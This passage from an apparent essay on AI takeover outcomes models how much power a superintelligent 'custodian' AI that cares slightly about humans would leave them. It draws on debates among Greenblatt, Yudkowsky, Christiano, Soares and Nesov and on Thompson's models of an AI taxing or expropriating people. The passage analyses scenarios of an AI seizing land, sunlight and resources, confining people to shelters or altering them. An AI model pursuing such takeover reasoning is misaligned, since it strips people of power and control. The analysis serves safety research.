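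For absolute caring, let H be the power in terawatts that the AI leaves to people. Suppose it values this at V × ln(1 + H), where V measures how much it cares. The logarithm means that each extra terawatt does less good than the one before. Suppose also that a terawatt spent on anything else is always worth 1 to the AI. It will keep giving people power until the next terawatt is worth the same in either use:

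V / (1 + H) = 1, so H = V − 1

If V is 0.5, people get nothing. If V is 20, they get 19 TW, enough for everyone to live decently on microbial food. To leave Earth all its sunlight, the AI would need a V of about 170,000. The formula doesn't include the AI's total wealth.

| Resource budget | Proportional caring, a billionth | Proportional caring, a trillionth | Absolute caring, V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
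| Sunlight reaching Earth | 170 MW | 170 kW | 19 TW |
| The Sun's whole output | 380,000 TW | 380 TW | 19 TW |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 105 Suns | a tenth of the Sun | 19 TW |

*Own calculations. The AI applies its share to the power it has at each stage, and a terawatt used elsewhere is always worth 1.*

The table makes absolute caring look more generous than it would be in the early years, when a terawatt put into industry grows. If the AI's industry doubled every year for ten years, one terawatt now would become 1,024 TW. An AI that cared about the final amount would value a terawatt put into industry now at about 1,000, so with a V of 20 it would give people nothing at first, when they most needed its help.

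Now suppose that the AI's other projects also bring diminishing returns, so that it values the power it keeps, A, at B × ln A. The next terawatt elsewhere is then worth B/A, and a rich AI will choose

H ≈ (V / B) × A

This is proportional caring again, and people's share is V/B. If everything else matters a billion times as much to the AI as people do, people get about a billionth. Much of the dispute about tiny motives therefore depends on whether the AI would ever have nearly enough of everything else.

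Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't. He expects training to produce an AI with about a hundred different aims, and he thinks at least one of them would probably always benefit from more energy. In the model, that aim means a terawatt used elsewhere would always be worth at least some fixed amount to the AI. Once the AI had enough power, all further power would go to that aim and the human allotment would stop growing. Untidy preferences make an AI more likely to care about people a little, as Christiano hopes, but also more likely to want something without limit.

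### Slight caring and slight shares

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised much the same objection without the algebra. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Likewise, if preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy, the AI has to compare Earth with that galaxy's hundred billion stars, and the billion other galaxies it would still have make no difference. The commenter concluded that a small motive achieves nothing unless the AI also has some special feature, such as a love of variety.

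Greenblatt replied that an agent cares slightly about people if it would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for them, even after learning how much it has. He wasn't assuming a love of variety or diminishing returns, and he would call the commenter's example a slight preference. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

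The commenter thought this described humans well but fit poorly with AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks. Another commenter argued that if an AI generally ignored the absolute size of a loss, many of its abilities would suffer.

Greenblatt's definition doesn't tell us how likely an AI is to give up a billionth of its resources, because it only describes an AI that is already willing to. His galaxy example is stronger, since it shows that at least one kind of intelligent being doesn't always take whatever is larger. But people who refuse to kill for a galaxy are probably following a rule against killing, not setting aside a fixed share of their wealth. An AI with such a rule might spare everyone at any level of wealth, but the rule alone would not make it leave them any countryside.

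### From survival to flourishing

Suppose the AI values humans' existence but not their flourishing. In the model of absolute caring, it then places a fixed value on people having bare subsistence and no extra value on their living any better. If that fixed value exceeds what their shelters require, the AI builds the shelters but provides nothing more, whether it controls one star or a whole galaxy.

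Greenblatt's case, in which the oceans have boiled and people live in shelters, fits this AI well. A similar AI that valued the number of living humans might use spare power to make more of them. At 1 kW per person, 380,000 TW would keep 380 trillion people alive in shelters (own calculation).

Nesov's claim that people will have good lives if the AI keeps them alive at all therefore depends on the order of its decisions. He imagines that the AI first sets aside resources for humanity and then uses them as well as it can. If those resources are well above what subsistence requires, he is very probably right, because a superintelligence would know how to use them well. But an AI that valued only human existence would never set aside more resources than the shelters required.

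A commenter on his essay calls the outcome fragile because people would die out if they mattered slightly less to the AI and would share power if they mattered slightly more. The models suggest a wider range between those two outcomes. With absolute caring, people get less than the equivalent of Earth's sunlight for any V from just above 1 up to 170,000. But in much of this range, people would not have a good life.

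An AI that valued people's own preferences would do more than keep them alive, because nearly everyone wants more than that. Greenblatt expects that much of the effort to keep humans alive would come from a wish to fulfil their preferences in a form they would recognise. If so, most people who survived would probably also live well.

Others in the discussion expect something more like a pleasant zoo, which the AI designs partly for its own purposes. One commenter lists small motives that could compete with the AI's respect for people, such as making Earth beautiful, restoring its ecosystems or filling it with law-abiding inhabitants. Anyone who argues that small motives matter must account for these too.

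Soares has a related worry that an AI might preserve an altered copy of humanity. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But people who set out to preserve nature might also change it to spare wild animals from suffering or to suit their own taste, and an AI might treat humanity the same way. Greater wealth wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could give the copy plenty of land and energy while the original people disappeared. An AI that only wanted people to be satisfied could also alter them to be content with less.

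Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. He argues that someone trying to help a weaker species would try something else if its members hated the result, and that ordinary respect for others includes letting them run their own lives. Soares answers that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

His concern is reasonable for an AI that keeps granting wishes. It applies less to one that gives people land, power and safety and then mostly leaves them alone. Such an AI would still have to settle hard questions, such as what to do when people's wishes conflict, but it wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for humans.

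### What if people were useful to the AI?

An AI might also treat people well because it profits from them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for humans but wants something they produce, zinc in his example. The AI limits how much it takes if people can punish theft or move to a rival AI that takes less. People under a custodian AI could neither punish it nor move to a rival.

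Thompson then considers an AI with no rivals. It can take everything now and gain S, but ruined people will produce less, so in every later period it gets only s. Or it can tax them and collect T in every period. If δ is the value it places on next period's gains relative to this period's, taxing is at least as good when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ), or δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if its discount factor δ is at least 0.78 (70 divided by 90, own calculation). Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because it doesn't age. He argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if this made them productive enough.

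Such an AI would give people more than what they need to survive only when it gained from doing so. It would have no reason to look after people too old to work, or to leave land as open country when it would gain more from a mine there.

The algebra is correct, but two of its inputs look wrong for a custodian AI. One is s, which Thompson counts as what impoverished people go on producing. An AI that seized the mine, the land and the sunlight could use them itself. If its machines earned 40 a year from them, s would rise to 40, and taxing would require a δ of at least 1.17 (own calculation). No δ below 1 is enough, so the AI's patience would not protect people.

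Thompson argues that the AI would still leave zinc to people because its attention would be worth more elsewhere. This is the principle of comparative advantage, under which even a country that is better at making everything gains by trading with a less productive one. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both sides survive and keep what they own. It doesn't show that trading with people earns more than taking their land. Horses were sent to glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

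The other doubtful input is δ. If the AI's industry doubles every year, one unit of resources now becomes two by next year, so a unit that arrives next year is worth half as much as one it has now. This makes δ 0.5 however long the AI expects to live, and the AI in the example would take everything at once. The argument from patience is therefore weak during fast early growth, which is also when human labour would be most useful.

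Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take what people have. People can then refuse to produce more than they need themselves, since the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. The AI will pay in advance if

β ≥ I / E

where E is what the zinc is worth to it, I is what it gains by ignoring people, and β is its discount for waiting. With E at 50 and I at 30, a β of 0.6 is enough (own calculation). This gives people real bargaining power over their future work. It gives them none over land, ore or sunlight, which already exist.

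Once human output is worth less to the AI than ignoring people, E falls below I and no β is high enough. There would also be nothing worth taxing. Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans only in his conclusion, where he suggests that people could bribe it to limit the harm it does. He adds that the greater the harm, the stronger their reason to find a way to pay. But a stronger reason to pay doesn't give people anything the AI wants.

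*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a general limit on what humans can get from an AI through exchange. They can get at most the fraction of the AI's output that it gains from their cooperation. Competition for human work can raise their share towards this limit but not past it, and the limit falls to zero as the AI stops depending on them.

As a rough calculation, suppose people contributed in proportion to their share of all computing. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 8.2 billion brains would provide about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the computing a mature Dyson swarm could do. That fraction of the Sun's output is about 3 GW, or 0.4 W per person (own calculation, using the earlier estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for the swarm). A human body needs about 100 W, so once such a swarm existed, people couldn't earn even their food by trading with the AI.
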